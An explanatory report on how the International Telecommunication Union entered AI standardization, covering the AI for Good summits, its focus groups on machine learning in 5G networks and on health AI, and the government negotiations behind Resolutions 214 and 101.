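# How the ITU expanded into AI standardization and made its case to lead

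## The ITU and the AI for Good summits, from 2017

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations specialized agency for telecommunications and digital technologies. Governments founded it in 1865 to connect their telegraph networks, and it has since taken on radio, satellites and mobile broadband. Today it coordinates the worldwide use of radio spectrum and satellite orbits, sets technical standards and helps poorer countries get connected. Its members include 194 states and over 1,000 companies, universities and other organizations, according to ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026).

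Since 2017 the ITU has also worked on artificial intelligence. It hosts a yearly summit in Geneva called AI for Good, and its technical groups write AI standards. Its Secretary-General, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, has argued for a large ITU role in the field. Its member governments disagree about how far that work may go, and much of the disagreement is about who makes which standards and by what procedure.

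### How the ITU makes a standard

The ITU has three sectors: radiocommunication (ITU-R), development (ITU-D) and standardization (ITU-T). ITU-T calls its standards Recommendations. Work on each one starts in a study group, a standing group with an assigned field. Study Group 13, for instance, handles future networks, and Study Group 17 handles security. Governments and companies submit written proposals, and the group's experts debate them until they agree on a draft.

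For most technical drafts, the study group then gives its consent and sends the text to members for a four-week "last call". If nobody sends a substantive objection, the draft becomes a Recommendation. Drafts with regulatory or policy consequences take longer because the ITU consults governments first. Although companies can write much of an ITU standard, any government delegation at the deciding meeting can block one of these drafts.

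ITU Recommendations are voluntary unless a government writes them into law or a buyer writes them into a contract. Many are widely adopted anyway, because equipment that doesn't follow them will not work with everyone else's. The usual example is H.264, a video compression format that the ITU developed jointly with other standards bodies and that phones and browsers worldwide can play.

A focus group is looser and temporary. ITU-T sets one up when a subject is new and many of the people who understand it are outside the membership. Chaesub Lee, then director of the ITU's standardization bureau, explained in ITU's *A global dialogue on AI’s potential for good* that anyone may join free of charge. A focus group can collect use cases and write reports or draft specifications, but it cannot approve a Recommendation. Its papers go to a parent study group, which may or may not build a standard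 on them.

Governments oversee the technical groups. According to *Access Alert* (2024), a briefing from the consultancy Access Partnership, the ITU's highest decision-making meeting is the Plenipotentiary Conference, held every four years, and an elected Council governs in between. The World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly (WTSA) also meets every four years but steers only ITU-T, deciding which study groups it has and what each one covers. Both meetings use resolutions to instruct the ITU's officials and groups on what to work on. The resolutions contain no standards. The main ones on AI are Resolution 214, from the 2022 Plenipotentiary Conference in Bucharest, and Resolution 101, from the 2024 WTSA in New Delhi.

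### The other standards bodies

Most general AI standards come from outside the ITU. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are non-governmental, and their members are national standards bodies, one per country, such as DIN in Germany. A company that wants a say works through its national body, which has one vote. A draft passes if at least two thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. The ITU instead looks for the absence of objections. A telecommunications ministry that sits in the ITU has no seat of its own in ISO or IEC, although in some countries, including China, the national standards body is itself part of the government.

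ISO and IEC set up a joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42, in 2017, the year of the first AI for Good summit. In December 2023 they published ISO/IEC 42001, one of the subcommittee's best-known standards. It is a management standard and does not depend on telecommunications. Its requirements apply to the organization that builds or uses AI, not to the design of any particular model. The organization must have an AI policy, make named people responsible, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, and keep reviewing how these measures work. An outside auditor can then certify the organization.

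The ITU's own AI work stays closer to its traditional fields. ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), the secretariat's yearly account to the Council, lists work on running networks with AI, predicting connection quality, securing AI agents, and, jointly with ISO and IEC, compressing images with learned models. It gives a total of over 470 AI standards and related publications. A year earlier, ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2025) counted over 315 standards. Both totals include drafts, but only the later one includes "related publications", so part of the increase may come from the change in what was counted. The ITU, ISO and IEC coordinate with each other, and they now share a database of over 800 AI standards and technical publications with the engineers' association IEEE.

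### June 2017

According to AI for Good's *About us*, the initiative grew out of the ITU's contacts with XPRIZE, a US foundation that runs prize competitions, particularly with its IBM Watson AI XPRIZE. Its promoters had already raised the idea at the 2016 WTSA, according to IT World Canada's *The summit of AI for social good*. In March 2017 the ITU (2017) announced the event as "a neutral platform for international dialogue" and promised guidance on responsible AI covering technology, ethics, standardization and policy.

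The summit ran from 7 to 9 June at the ITU's headquarters in Geneva. The ITU and XPRIZE organized it with twenty UN agencies as partners, and some 500 people came, among them researchers from Stanford and Berkeley and executives from Microsoft, Google and Facebook. (The count in ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit Report* (2017) is "over 500"; Houlin Zhao, then Secretary-General, told the closing session "more than 470".)

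Zhao partly cited timing to explain why a telecommunications agency was holding a summit on AI, according to ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit* (2017), a rough transcript of the opening. A program had beaten one of the world's best Go players the year before. The chairman of Nokia had talked to him about AI for an hour and a half over lunch the previous day. In February, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had telephoned to ask for briefings on the subject. Zhao added that Guterres thought of the summit as a UN event and not merely an ITU one. He also reminded the audience that video on their smartphones depended on H.264.

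The summit report argued from development that AI needs large amounts of data, which countries can get only through mass digitization, and that this requires affordable broadband, which is the ITU's business. In an interview before the 2018 summit, Lee gave more technical reasons. He expected AI to affect nearly everything the ITU standardizes, from network management to video coding, and thought the ITU's main near-term contribution would be in data management. His is the strongest of the three arguments, but it covers AI inside networks and does little to explain why the ITU should host a discussion of hunger or the future of work.

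Standards took up little of the three days. Participants thought standardization might help give many players a fair chance in AI. Thomas Wiegand, executive director of the Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin and a pioneer of H.264, suggested the only concrete candidate, the use of machine learning in communications, which he thought "could well be standardized". One of the sixteen discussion groups wanted to encourage open standardization worldwide. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, argued that any fixed set of rules for AI would rapidly fall behind, forbidding things it should allow and allowing things it should forbid. He was talking about regulation, but a standard that takes years to agree has the same problem.

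### From 500 visitors to 12,000

The second summit, in May 2018, shifted from discussion to projects. Intellectual Property Watch (2018) reported that Zhao wanted it to spur concrete projects. Teams pitched uses of AI to mentors, who judged whether each idea was feasible and could grow. The series later became a year-round programme with over 150 online events a year, and the yearly gathering in Geneva kept growing.

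The ITU reports over 11,000 participants from 169 countries for 2025 and over 12,000 from 177 for July 2026. Euronews' *AI for Good summit takes place in Geneva* (2026) also reported a visitor record. But both ITU figures cover two events. In each year the summit shared its week with a meeting of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN process on digital development that dates from the early 2000s and has its own following. In 2026 the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance also met back to back with them. The 500 participants in 2017 came for AI for Good alone. The summit has clearly grown a lot, but the published figures don't establish that it now draws 12,000 people on its own.

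The ITU's online networking platform, the Neural Network, has also grown. According to an ITU speech, it had 20,000 members in 2023. It had over 43,000 in May 2025 and over 55,000 by March 2026.

### What the platform produces

Much of AI for Good's output is training and competitions. The AI Skills Coalition offers more than 200 courses in 13 languages through 70 partners, according to another ITU speech. The ITU is also working with Google.org and the musician will.i.am's foundation to prepare courses for high-school teachers and AI clubs for pupils in Ghana, Nigeria, South Africa, Kenya and Côte d'Ivoire. Start-ups compete in the Innovation Factory. Students from more than 50 countries have built robots for a youth challenge, and programmers have entered machine-learning contests, one of which produced a language model for health questionnaires.

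The ITU also compiles a yearly list of AI projects across the UN system. The 2023 edition had 408 entries from 47 agencies, and the 2025 edition had 729. The list now feeds a searchable public database of over 800 entries, which the ITU built with the UN Development Programme and UNESCO. This is probably among the ITU's most useful AI work, because the secretariat knows of no other directory that covers the whole UN.

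In one of the reports on use cases, *Unlocking AI's Potential to Serve Humanity*, Fournier-Tombs, Siddiqui and Ham (2026) describe applications in robotics, mapping and communications networks, such as exoskeletons for rehabilitation and drones that carry aid into disaster areas. All three work at the United Nations University, and they wrote the report with close support from the ITU's staff. It is a good guide to what was shown at the summits, but it does not independently test whether the summits made a difference. The ITU's reports to its Council do not test this either, as they mostly give numbers of members, courses, events and projects. The secretariat did, however, review more than 100 of its AI activities in 2025 to decide which to expand, keep or close.

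### Who pays, and who may speak

Sponsors have paid for part of AI for Good from the beginning. The 2017 sponsors were the consultancy PwC, the Kay Family Foundation and one or two smaller backers. PwC returned in 2018, when an ITU page also showed the logo of its rival EY. The ITU (2026) lists a 2025 contribution of 20,000 Swiss francs from Innovate Australia to sponsor that year's summit. Switzerland co-convenes the event. In 2025 and again in 2026, the secretariat asked the Council for more money for AI.

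It is harder to tell how much of the total comes from companies. In 2024 the ITU as a whole took in 33.77 million francs in voluntary contributions and sponsorships. Member states gave 58 per cent, the UN and other international organizations 24 per cent, non-members 11 per cent, and the companies and universities that belong to the ITU 7 per cent. Those shares cover everything the ITU does, so they don't show who funds the summit.

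Company influence became a public issue in July 2025. Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist who leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, was due to give a keynote on AI for social good, but that morning the organizers told her to change her slides or accept an on-stage interview instead. She described the negotiation in *AI for good, with caveats*, an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (Goudarzi, 2025). She took out mentions of Gaza, Palestine and Israel, changed "genocide" to "war crimes", and dropped a slide that accused Meta of illegally downloading data. She refused to remove a slide that opposed AI for war crimes and carried the logos of Microsoft, Amazon, Google Cloud, Palantir and Cisco, and the organizers eventually allowed it.

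More broadly, Birhane charged that a "corporate agenda" had taken over the summit. She pointed to the many technology executives on the programme and to the organizers' pride in attendance, sponsorships and numbers of apps, none of which she accepts as a measure of better lives. Coda Story published a shortened version of her account along with the ITU's response. In its response, the ITU said that all speakers were welcome to share their personal viewpoints, but it did not deny asking for the cuts to her talk.

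Birhane's account holds up on the narrow point that the organizers tried to control what a keynote speaker showed and partly succeeded. The wider charge is harder to judge. In the interview she attributes the demands to the organizers and names no sponsor behind them, and the edits about Israel and Palestine look more like the caution of an organization that answers to 194 governments. Still, protecting company logos is awkward for an event that presents itself as neutral, and companies have since taken a more central role in it. When the new AI for Good Global Commission first met at the 2026 summit, its co-chairs were President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, with Bogdan-Martin as vice-chair.

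### From the summit to the study groups

The AI for Good summits bring the ITU partners and publicity. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley, told the final plenary in 2017 that bringing so many UN agencies and AI people together was "a near miracle"; he had tried it himself and failed. His remarks appear in ITU's *Closing Session* (2017), a rough transcript of the session, which was moderated by Bogdan-Martin, then the ITU's chief of strategy. The number of UN partners has since risen from 20 to 53, according to the 2025 count in ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*. The secretariat told the Council in 2026 that AI for Good creates "viral moments that significantly elevate ITU's visibility and credibility".

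The summits have no procedure for approving standards. A proposal made at a summit must go through a study group and be approved by the members, like any other, and an attendee who wants to draft a Recommendation must join the ITU or come as part of a member's delegation. The summits' popularity also does not extend the ITU's remit beyond what its member governments have agreed to. The Plenipotentiary Conference passed its first resolution on AI in 2022, five years after the summits began.

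The summits can still contribute to the technical work. Lee described them as preparation for it, a way for the ITU's engineers to learn where AI was heading in business and policy as well as in technology. Focus groups are the natural next step because they are open to the same outsiders who attend the summit in Geneva each July. At the 2026 summit, the ITU announced a focus group on agentic AI, meaning systems that act on a user's behalf, to work on digital identity for these agents and on holding them accountable. The pattern dates from the first year, and by the summer of 2018 the ITU had focus groups on AI for health and on machine learning in 5G networks, the latter close to what Wiegand had suggested.

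## The focus groups on 5G networks and on health, 2017 to 2023

The focus groups on machine learning in 5G networks and on AI for health are a reasonable test of what the ITU can contribute technically, since the first worked in the ITU's usual field and the second well outside it. Wiegand chaired the health group. His colleague Slawomir Stanczak, who ran the wireless department at the Heinrich Hertz Institute, chaired the 5G group (Fraunhofer HHI, 2018).

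### Machine learning in 5G networks

Study Group 13 created the 5G group in November 2017, according to ITU's *Focus Group on Machine Learning for Future Networks including 5G*. The group worked from January 2018 to July 2020 and approved ten technical specifications. ITU (2020), a notice to other standards bodies, lists four that Study Group 13 had already published, three of them as Recommendations, and six that it was still considering.

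The central recommendation is Y.3172, from 2019. It leaves the choice of algorithm open and describes the parts a network needs around a machine-learning model, so that operators and suppliers can divide up the work and connect the results. Most of these parts form a pipeline from where data originates to where the network acts.

Suppose an operator wants to move capacity to the streets around a stadium before a match. (The figures here are invented.) The pipeline would work like this:

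1. The sources are the base stations near the stadium, which report every few seconds how busy they are.
2. A collector gathers these reports.
3. A preprocessor throws out faulty readings and averages the rest over five minutes, so that the model can use them.
4. The model predicts that in half an hour video traffic will need 90 per cent of local capacity. It currently has 60 per cent.
5. A policy function compares that output with the operator's rules. One rule reserves 15 per cent for the emergency services, so video can have 85 per cent at most.
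6. A distributor works out which equipment has to change its settings and sends the instructions.
7. The equipment that receives them, which Y.3172 calls the sink, changes the shares.

The base stations keep sending data, so the operator soon learns whether the prediction was right. The policy step prevents a wrong prediction from leading directly to a bad decision, at least in situations covered by a written rule.

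Y.3172 also provides for a sandbox, a separate environment where the operator trains and tests models before using them on the live network. In the stadium example, the operator could replay last season's matches and compare the predicted load with the real one. According to a later specification from the focus group, operators want this because they worry that machine learning will degrade service. Their concerns are that the models are hard to understand, the training data is incomplete and some methods learn by trial and error.

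The last main component is an orchestrator, which sets up and manages the pipelines. The operator describes what it wants, and the orchestrator selects a model and a location for each function. It might put the model in a central data centre and the preprocessor close to the base stations, to avoid sending all the raw data across the network. If the predictions get worse, it can bring in a retrained model from the sandbox.

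Several Recommendations build on this design. Y.3173 gives a method for grading a network's autonomy, and Y.3174 covers data collection and handling. Y.3176 covers marketplaces where operators can obtain models, and Y.3181 expands on the sandbox. Other specifications from the group apply machine learning to network slicing, in which several virtual networks share the same equipment.

There is little evidence that operators use any of them. In 2020 the ITU ran a competition on applying its architecture in 5G networks, and several hundred professionals and students signed up. By 2026 Study Group 2 was working on a toolkit for integrating machine learning into 5G, according to the ITU. But neither that account nor the closing notice names an operator that runs a live network on Y.3172. Use would be hard to detect, because a competent engineer might build much the same pipeline without having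 read the Recommendation. Manufacturers also build 5G equipment mainly to the specifications of 3GPP, an industry partnership that has defined its own network function for data analytics. Y.3172 has probably been most useful as a common vocabulary.

### The plan for testing health AI

Study Group 16, which then handled multimedia, founded the health group in July 2018 at a meeting in Ljubljana. ITU's *Focus Group on Artificial Intelligence for Health* describes it as a partnership with the World Health Organization (WHO) to build a standard framework for assessing AI in diagnosis, triage and treatment decisions. The group closed on 30 September 2023, after holding 19 full meetings and completing 36 documents, which it called deliverables. According to the final report, ITU's *Shaping ethics, regulation and standardization in AI for health*, more than 1,000 experts took part over the five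 years.

The group wanted to standardize how medical algorithms are tested. Its ITU terms of reference ruled out standardizing the algorithms themselves. Each of 24 topic groups took a disease or a task, such as tuberculosis, snakebite or symptom checking. The topic group was to define a model's inputs and required outputs, assemble test cases with known answers, and choose the metrics. Developers would then submit their models, and an assessment platform would run them on cases the developers had never seen.

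The test cases must stay secret because a developer who has them can tune a model to score well on them without making it work any better for new patients. Testing every model on the same cases with the same metrics also lets a health ministry compare products whose makers would otherwise each choose a flattering test.

Some of the companies whose symptom checkers were to be evaluated helped design the evaluation. *Online Symptom Checkers*, a 2022 paper on evaluating such products, lists Ada, Healthily, Babylon and Buoy Health as participants in the symptom group. They knew the products and had cases to draw on, but their involvement increased the need for an outside body to hold the data and run the tests.

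### A trial audit of three models

In 2020 members of the focus group tried its assessment methods on real models. *ML4H Auditing* (Oala, Fehr and colleagues, 2020) covers three models, used to detect diabetic retinopathy (an eye disease), detect Alzheimer's disease, and classify blood cells for leukaemia diagnosis. The auditors chose these partly because the developers could share both the model and test data. Each developer filled in a questionnaire, which took half an hour to two hours. The auditors then looked for bias between groups of patients, checked which features drove the predictions, and distorted the inputs to see whether performance dropped.

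The eye model was supposed to help detect the disease early, but it only sorted images into normal and diseased, which the auditors said was a different task. Its developers reported performance comparable to a clinician's but gave no details of the analysis. About 63 per cent of the people in the test set had a recorded diabetes duration of zero years, and it was unclear whether they had diabetes. Maps of the image areas that influenced the model's output were noisy and suggested that it was not using relevant features such as arteries.

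The auditors of the Alzheimer's model found that its developers had dropped 1,472 of 2,254 records from two public research collections because the people in them had mild cognitive impairment or fell into some other category. The questionnaire did not mention this. The exclusion matters because telling healthy people from clear Alzheimer's cases is easier than classifying the people in between, whom doctors also see. The developers were working on adding the mild cases, which significantly lowered the model's performance.

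They had also kept no separate test set, so the auditors retrained the model on 586 of the remaining people and tested it on the other 196. It missed 15 per cent of the Alzheimer's cases from one collection and 31 per cent of those from the other. It missed half the cases among people in their fifties, but that group had only seven members. The published confidence intervals are also too narrow. They match a calculation based on everyone in each group, but a miss rate concerns only people who have the disease. The gap between the two collections may indicate a problem, but its size is uncertain.

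The leukaemia model did best. It based its predictions on the white blood cell rather than the background, and they were robust to most of 16 kinds of distortion on a sample of 73 images. The auditors could not check it for bias because the images came without information about the patients, and nobody had yet validated it on data from another source.

I would be hard to read these results and conclude that the exercise was pointless.

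The audit found faults that a single accuracy score would have hidden, and the developers were told about them. But it did not test the benchmarking plan, because the test data came from the developers or from public collections, and the three models performed different tasks, so they could not be compared. Oala and colleagues also note that the audit did not cover clinical validation or how well the models generalize.

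For a second, more ambitious round of audits, ITU's *DEL7.3 Update* (2022) lists eleven use cases, each with a team of up to eight people drawn equally from AI, medicine, regulation and ethics. Every team was to produce a report, a scientific paper and a script to repeat the audit automatically. Two of the listed topic groups, psychiatry and snakebite, had no update by the focus group's last meeting in July 2023, and the meeting archived their work.

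### What the health group left behind

The guidance is the most solid part of the health group's work. WHO staff led the work on ethics guidance, which was ready first, and WHO published it. ITU (2023) describes four phases of clinical evaluation: checking whether the model suits its purpose, testing the algorithm on data, testing it in clinical use, and monitoring it afterwards. Some topic groups also did useful research. One studied AI-assisted cervical screening with 700 women with HIV in rural Kenya.

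The benchmarking service did not get beyond a proof of concept. More than 40 people contributed to the platform, and its prototype ran in several trials. At the last meeting, the next steps still included deciding how to get test data to the submitted models and developing an example benchmark, according to ITU's *Report of the 19th meeting (Meeting S) of the Focus Group* (2023). The ITU list of published deliverables has topic descriptions for 15 of the 24 topic groups, but it lacks the documents on the evaluation process, the assessment methods and the platform. The tests used in the 2020 audit came from the draft on assessment methods.

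Data was a large part of the difficulty. The group on disease outbreaks had German data, algorithms and metrics in internal use, and was asking lawyers how to make them available for benchmarking. Other topic groups had similar problems. Henry Hoffmann of Ada Health, who co-led the symptom group, thought that the focus group still needed a neutral organization to collect the data and run the benchmarks, five years after it began work under two UN agencies.

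Money was also tight, and the ITU acknowledges that the results would not have been possible without two grants from the Swiss foundation Fondation Botnar, which paid for the platform and for meetings with participants from poorer countries.

The final report calls the work "far from complete" and says the group did not address large language models, because they became popular only when the group was about to close. The omission matters more now that people ask general chatbots medical questions, since these chatbots do not fit neatly into any of the 24 topics.

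The ITU, WHO and the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) launched a successor to the focus group, the Global Initiative on AI for Health, on 5 July 2023. Each agency has three seats on its steering committee. The ITU's description of the initiative's plans includes the benchmarking framework, but gives at least as much space to sharing knowledge, pooling funds and running programmes in 12 to 18 countries at first. According to the ITU, the initiative had restructured and adopted a roadmap by December 2025. The focus group's documents went to Study Group 16, now part of Study Group 21, as material for standards. ITU (2025) records a British contribution about them in June 2025, nearly two years after the focus group closed.

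The 5G group finished in half the time, and its parent study group could judge the drafts itself because its members know networks. In health, the ITU supplied the open membership, the secretariat and much of the computing, while the medical authority came from WHO, hospitals and regulators. The comparison somewhat favors the 5G group, which could design an architecture on paper without patient records and did not have to show that it improved a network before it was approved. Still, the ITU could turn the 5G work into Recommendations largely on its own, which it could not have done with the health work.

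### What the study groups were working on by 2026

Study Group 13 has taken the 5G work furthest. Y.3172 adds machine learning pipelines to a network designed without them. The newer Focus Group on AI-Native Networks is studying how the architecture would have to change if AI were part of the design from the start. The study group is also working on load balancing, on how AI agents communicate and cooperate, and on a benchmarking framework for generative AI in telecommunications. The benchmarking framework applies the health group's idea to a field where ITU members hold much of the relevant data.

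Other study groups have taken on narrower topics. Study Group 11 has a new standard on methods and metrics for monitoring machine learning, and Study Group 12 is writing guidance on models that predict the quality of a connection. Study Group 5 has a standard on assessing the environmental impact of AI systems.

AI agents raise a security problem that suits Study Group 17. When an agent requests access to a service on somebody's behalf, the service must verify whose agent it is and what the owner has allowed it to do. The group's emerging standards cover threats, trust frameworks and identity management for agents. This is close to the ITU's older work on digital certificates, and it may be where the organization has most to offer on agents.

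Study Group 21 covers a much wider range of subjects. The ITU credits it with more than 150 published AI-related Recommendations as of November 2025, in areas that include video surveillance, the metaverse and intelligent vehicles. It has a new standard and a new focus group on embodied AI, meaning AI that acts through a physical body such as a robot's. It is also developing indicators of trustworthiness and ways to evaluate AI models and datasets. These subjects need not involve telecommunications, and they bring the study group's work close to the general AI standards that ISO and IEC write in SC 42.

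## How governments defined the ITU's AI mandate, 2018 to 2025

The ITU may write standards on robots or trustworthy models only if its member governments have authorized that work. Their first attempt to agree on a resolution about AI failed in 2018, and they did not agree on one until 2022.

### The failure in Dubai

When the Plenipotentiary Conference met in Dubai in the autumn of 2018, the ITU had already held two AI for Good summits and started the focus groups on 5G networks and on health. Governments had given it no instructions on AI. In Dubai they negotiated a working draft, ITU's *Proposals for new Resolution on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which reached its eleventh revision on 12 November. The final plenary, which ran until 5:30 in the morning, rejected the draft.

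According to RIPE Labs (2018), the blog of the registry that allocates internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, governments could not agree on the resolution. Some wanted it to limit the ITU's AI work and explicitly exclude "regulatory guidance or governance for AI technologies", but others would not accept that.

Delegates at the same conference had a similar argument about the phrase "frontier technologies". Some thought it too broad, since other UN bodies also use it for biotechnology, and delegates settled on "emerging telecommunications/ICTs" instead. ITU resolutions use "telecommunications/ICTs" to mark the limits of the ITU's field (ICTs are information and communication technologies). Delegates even reached a compromise on internet services such as Skype and Netflix, which some governments had wanted the ITU to consider regulating. The resulting resolution covers training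 and best practices.

In *Recap of the 2018 ITU Plenipotentiary*, internet governance consultant Samantha Dickinson (2018) writes that many developing countries wanted the ITU's advice on the new digital services reaching them. They could not tell whether these services were useful, harmful or both. They trusted the ITU, but did not believe that developed countries, whose companies made most of the services, had their best interests at heart.

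Many developed countries feared what they called mission creep, in which the ITU would take on one neighbouring subject after another, duplicating work under way elsewhere and giving advice in fields it did not understand. Most delegates to a Plenipotentiary Conference come from telecommunications or ICT ministries, and the ITU's staff are specialists in the same field, but the agenda in Dubai included digital finance and human trafficking. About a decade earlier, the ITU had also tried to take a role in managing internet addresses, which regional registries were already handling.

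The objection about expertise is correct about the ITU's staff, but the ITU can borrow expertise, as it did from WHO and hospitals for the health focus group. Dickinson points out that a specialist body with no knowledge of ICTs may also fail at designing its own digital tools. Duplication is the harder objection to answer. ISO and IEC had set up SC 42 the year before, and every extra venue means more meetings for governments to follow, which is hardest on the small administrations that most wanted help. But a telecommunications ministry without its own seat in SC 42 cannot simply go there instead.

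### Resolution 214

The next Plenipotentiary Conference, in Bucharest in 2022, elected Bogdan-Martin as Secretary-General over a Russian candidate who received 25 votes. It also passed the ITU's first resolution on AI.

European governments had submitted a cautious draft through CEPT, their conference of postal and telecommunications administrations. CEPT's *ECP 28* (2022) mainly proposed helping member states use information and advice that already existed in the ITU and elsewhere. The Europeans also wanted the Secretary-General to keep AI activities within the ITU's "mandate and core competencies" and to avoid duplication. Their preamble stated that many of the social, economic and ethical issues around AI were "outside the mandate of the ITU".

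Access Partnership's *The ITU's Plenipotentiary Conference 2022* (2022), a summary of the second week, reports that other governments wanted the ITU to play a larger part. One contentious idea was that the ITU should raise awareness of AI's economic and social impact, which opponents said several other international organizations were already doing.

In *Resolution 214* (Bucharest, 2022), governments gave the ITU two main tasks, both "within its mandate and core competencies". One is to continue its work on AI related to telecommunications/ICTs, especially AI that makes networks more efficient, such as the pipelines in Y.3172. The other is to foster a telecommunications/ICT "ecosystem" in which people can deploy AI. For instance, a country that wants to use AI in its clinics first needs affordable broadband between them.

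The mandate is what the ITU's treaties and resolutions allow it to do, while its core competencies are, on an ordinary reading, the things it is good at. Under this limit, an opponent of a new project can accept that the mandate is broad enough and still object that the ITU lacks the skill. The resolution defines neither "core competencies" nor "ecosystem". "Ecosystem" is especially vague, since it could mean only cables and spectrum or also include data centres, skills and national policy.

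Governments reached agreement mostly by leaving the Dubai dispute out of Resolution 214. The resolution neither excludes nor permits regulatory guidance or AI governance. It also omits the European sentence about issues outside the ITU's mandate. The preamble instead notes that UNESCO, the OECD, the ISO/IEC joint technical committee and others are working on AI within their own mandates.

The instructions do not mention standards, an omission that matters for the later disputes, though "continue the work" plainly covers what the study groups were already doing. The Secretary-General must also report every year on any AI activity, which gave governments a regular occasion to argue about AI. The Europeans had asked for reports only on activities of major strategic or financial importance.

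In *Key takeaways from the 2022 ITU Plenipotentiary* (2022), the digital rights organization Global Partners Digital expected the resolution to have modest effects, such as guidance documents and toolkits, and not to change the ITU's mandate. It warned, however, that the resolution might encourage later attempts to widen the ITU's work, including into technical standards that other bodies write, as had happened with the internet of things. It also predicted AI resolutions at the 2024 standardization assembly and the 2025 development conference, and both passed one.

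### A working group that the Council refused

By 2024 the secretariat had counted over 220 AI standards published or in development, and some governments wanted closer control of the programme. In June, China, Brazil, Cuba, Russia and Pakistan submitted their *Proposal to establish a Council working group on artificial intelligence* (2024) to the Council. According to the ITU record of the debate, supporters argued that the group would provide strategic guidance, coordinate the ITU's three sectors and make AI more inclusive.

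A sizeable number of councillors objected to creating a new group. They thought Resolution 214 and the existing UN coordination on AI were enough. The Council's working groups already had crowded agendas, the staff felt overloaded, and another group would cost money and risk duplicating others' work. They also wanted to wait for the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation that governments were still negotiating in New York.

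The chair asked participants to talk informally with the Chinese delegation. A week later, China reported a compromise, according to the ITU's *Summary record of the eleventh plenary meeting* (2024). The Council would not create a group for AI, but an existing working group on the World Summit on the Information Society and the Sustainable Development Goals would receive the Secretary-General's AI reports, take contributions from members and monitor the ITU's AI work. One councillor and one observer said they would still have preferred a separate group.

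Some councillors worried instead that reporting requirements would slow the secretariat's own contributions to the UN. A government may want the ITU to do more on AI without wanting the ITU's officials to decide what that work should be. The Chinese proposal would have given member states more influence over the programme, but that would not in itself have expanded the ITU's role in AI.

### Three drafts for New Delhi

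The World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly opened in New Delhi in October 2024 with three draft resolutions on AI.

The Asia-Pacific Telecommunity's *Draft new resolution [APT-AI]* (2024) was about safety and trustworthiness. China led the work on it, with help from India, Malaysia and Iran, according to the regional group's page *New Res (AI)*. That page is labelled for the 2025 development conference, but the proposal went to the 2024 assembly. It is an addendum to an assembly document, is dated 22 September 2024, and contains instructions for ITU-T study groups.

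The Asia-Pacific governments defined AI safety as AI operating without "intolerable or unacceptable risks" in telecommunications/ICT environments. For example, an automated system that reroutes traffic must not cut off emergency calls. They wanted study groups to write Recommendations on safety and trustworthiness, including definitions and assessment procedures, and to study risk assessment, adversarial attacks and ways to reduce bias. They said global standards for testing the safety of AI in telecommunications were urgent.

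RCC (2024), a proposal from Russia and neighbouring states in the Regional Commonwealth in the field of Communications, was broader, describing AI's role in energy, transport, health care, education, employment and agriculture. It gave the study groups no instructions but invited the Council to create a working group on AI, which the Council had declined to do four months earlier.

Australia, Canada and the United States' *Draft new resolution [AUS/CAN/USA-AI]* (2024) was the narrowest of the three. Australia belongs to the Asia-Pacific Telecommunity, so it was co-sponsoring a rival to its own region's text. The adopted *Resolution 101* (2024) has almost exactly the same title as this draft and much of the same structure. The main differences are these:

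| Clause | Australia-Canada-US draft | Resolution 101 as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on study groups | "within their mandates and core competencies" | "within their mandates" |
| What they write | Recommendations | Recommendations, guidelines, best practices and assessment procedures |
| Subjects listed | Operation, management, security, multimedia services | Also energy, reliability, the internet of things and efficiency tools; "multimedia services" becomes "services" |
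| Reviewing existing standards | AI "in telecommunications/ICTs" | AI "in relation to telecommunications/ICTs" |
| Trustworthiness | Only in the title of a UN resolution it recalls | In two further preamble clauses, both about AI in telecommunications/ICTs |
| AI for Good | Noted in the preamble | Noted in the preamble; the secretariat must also support it |
| Other standards bodies | ISO/IEC joint committee named as an example | No example named; past cooperation with ISO and IEC recalled |
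| Oversight by members | No specific body | Invitation to monitor AI work through the existing Council working group |

Most of the additions have an obvious source. The Asia-Pacific draft included the list of guidelines, best practices and assessment procedures, and it also mentioned energy and the internet of things. The clause on cooperation with ISO and IEC is nearly identical to one in the Russian-led draft. The oversight clause repeats the Council's compromise from June.

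The removal of "core competencies" from the standardization assembly's instructions has a limited effect, because the phrase remains in Resolution 214. That resolution applies to the whole ITU and comes from the Plenipotentiary Conference, which outranks the assembly. But a delegate who wants to stop a study group project can no longer cite the phrase from the assembly's own instructions.

The clause on AI for Good is the only instruction in Resolution 101 with no tie to telecommunications/ICTs. It requires the secretariat to help the platform identify practical uses of AI for sustainable development in general. Resolution 214 already contained a similar instruction, so the ITU has had permission since 2022 to host discussions of AI in farming or medicine. That permission covers finding and spreading applications, but not writing standards for them.

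### What the assembly refused

Negotiators rejected the Council working group and an instruction to work on AI safety and trustworthiness, according to the DNS Research Federation's *WTSA-24* (2024). The federation opposes a larger ITU role in internet standards and treats both rejections as successes. It credits young delegates from South Africa and Brazil with steering the AI resolution through. It writes that "non-democratic governments" have repeatedly tried to expand the ITU's role in internet standards over two decades. Democracies were also involved in the rejected AI proposals. Brazil had co-sponsored the working group in June, and India had helped with the safety draft.

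The Asia-Pacific case for a safety instruction was better than its defeat suggests. All four of the region's proposed instructions to study groups applied to AI in telecommunications/ICTs, and network engineers ought to assess whether an automated network behaves safely. That work is closer to the ITU's expertise than some of what Study Group 21 already does. But methods for assessing bias or risk in a network operator's model would look much like methods for any other model, so a government worried about mission creep could reasonably expect the work to spread beyond telecommunications.

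Resolution 101 still includes part of what the Asia-Pacific group wanted. The group's draft called for assessment procedures "on AI safety and trustworthiness". The adopted text keeps the procedures but applies them to subjects such as reliability and security, which partly overlap with safety and trustworthiness. For example, a study group could test whether an AI system keeps a network running under attack without calling it safety work.

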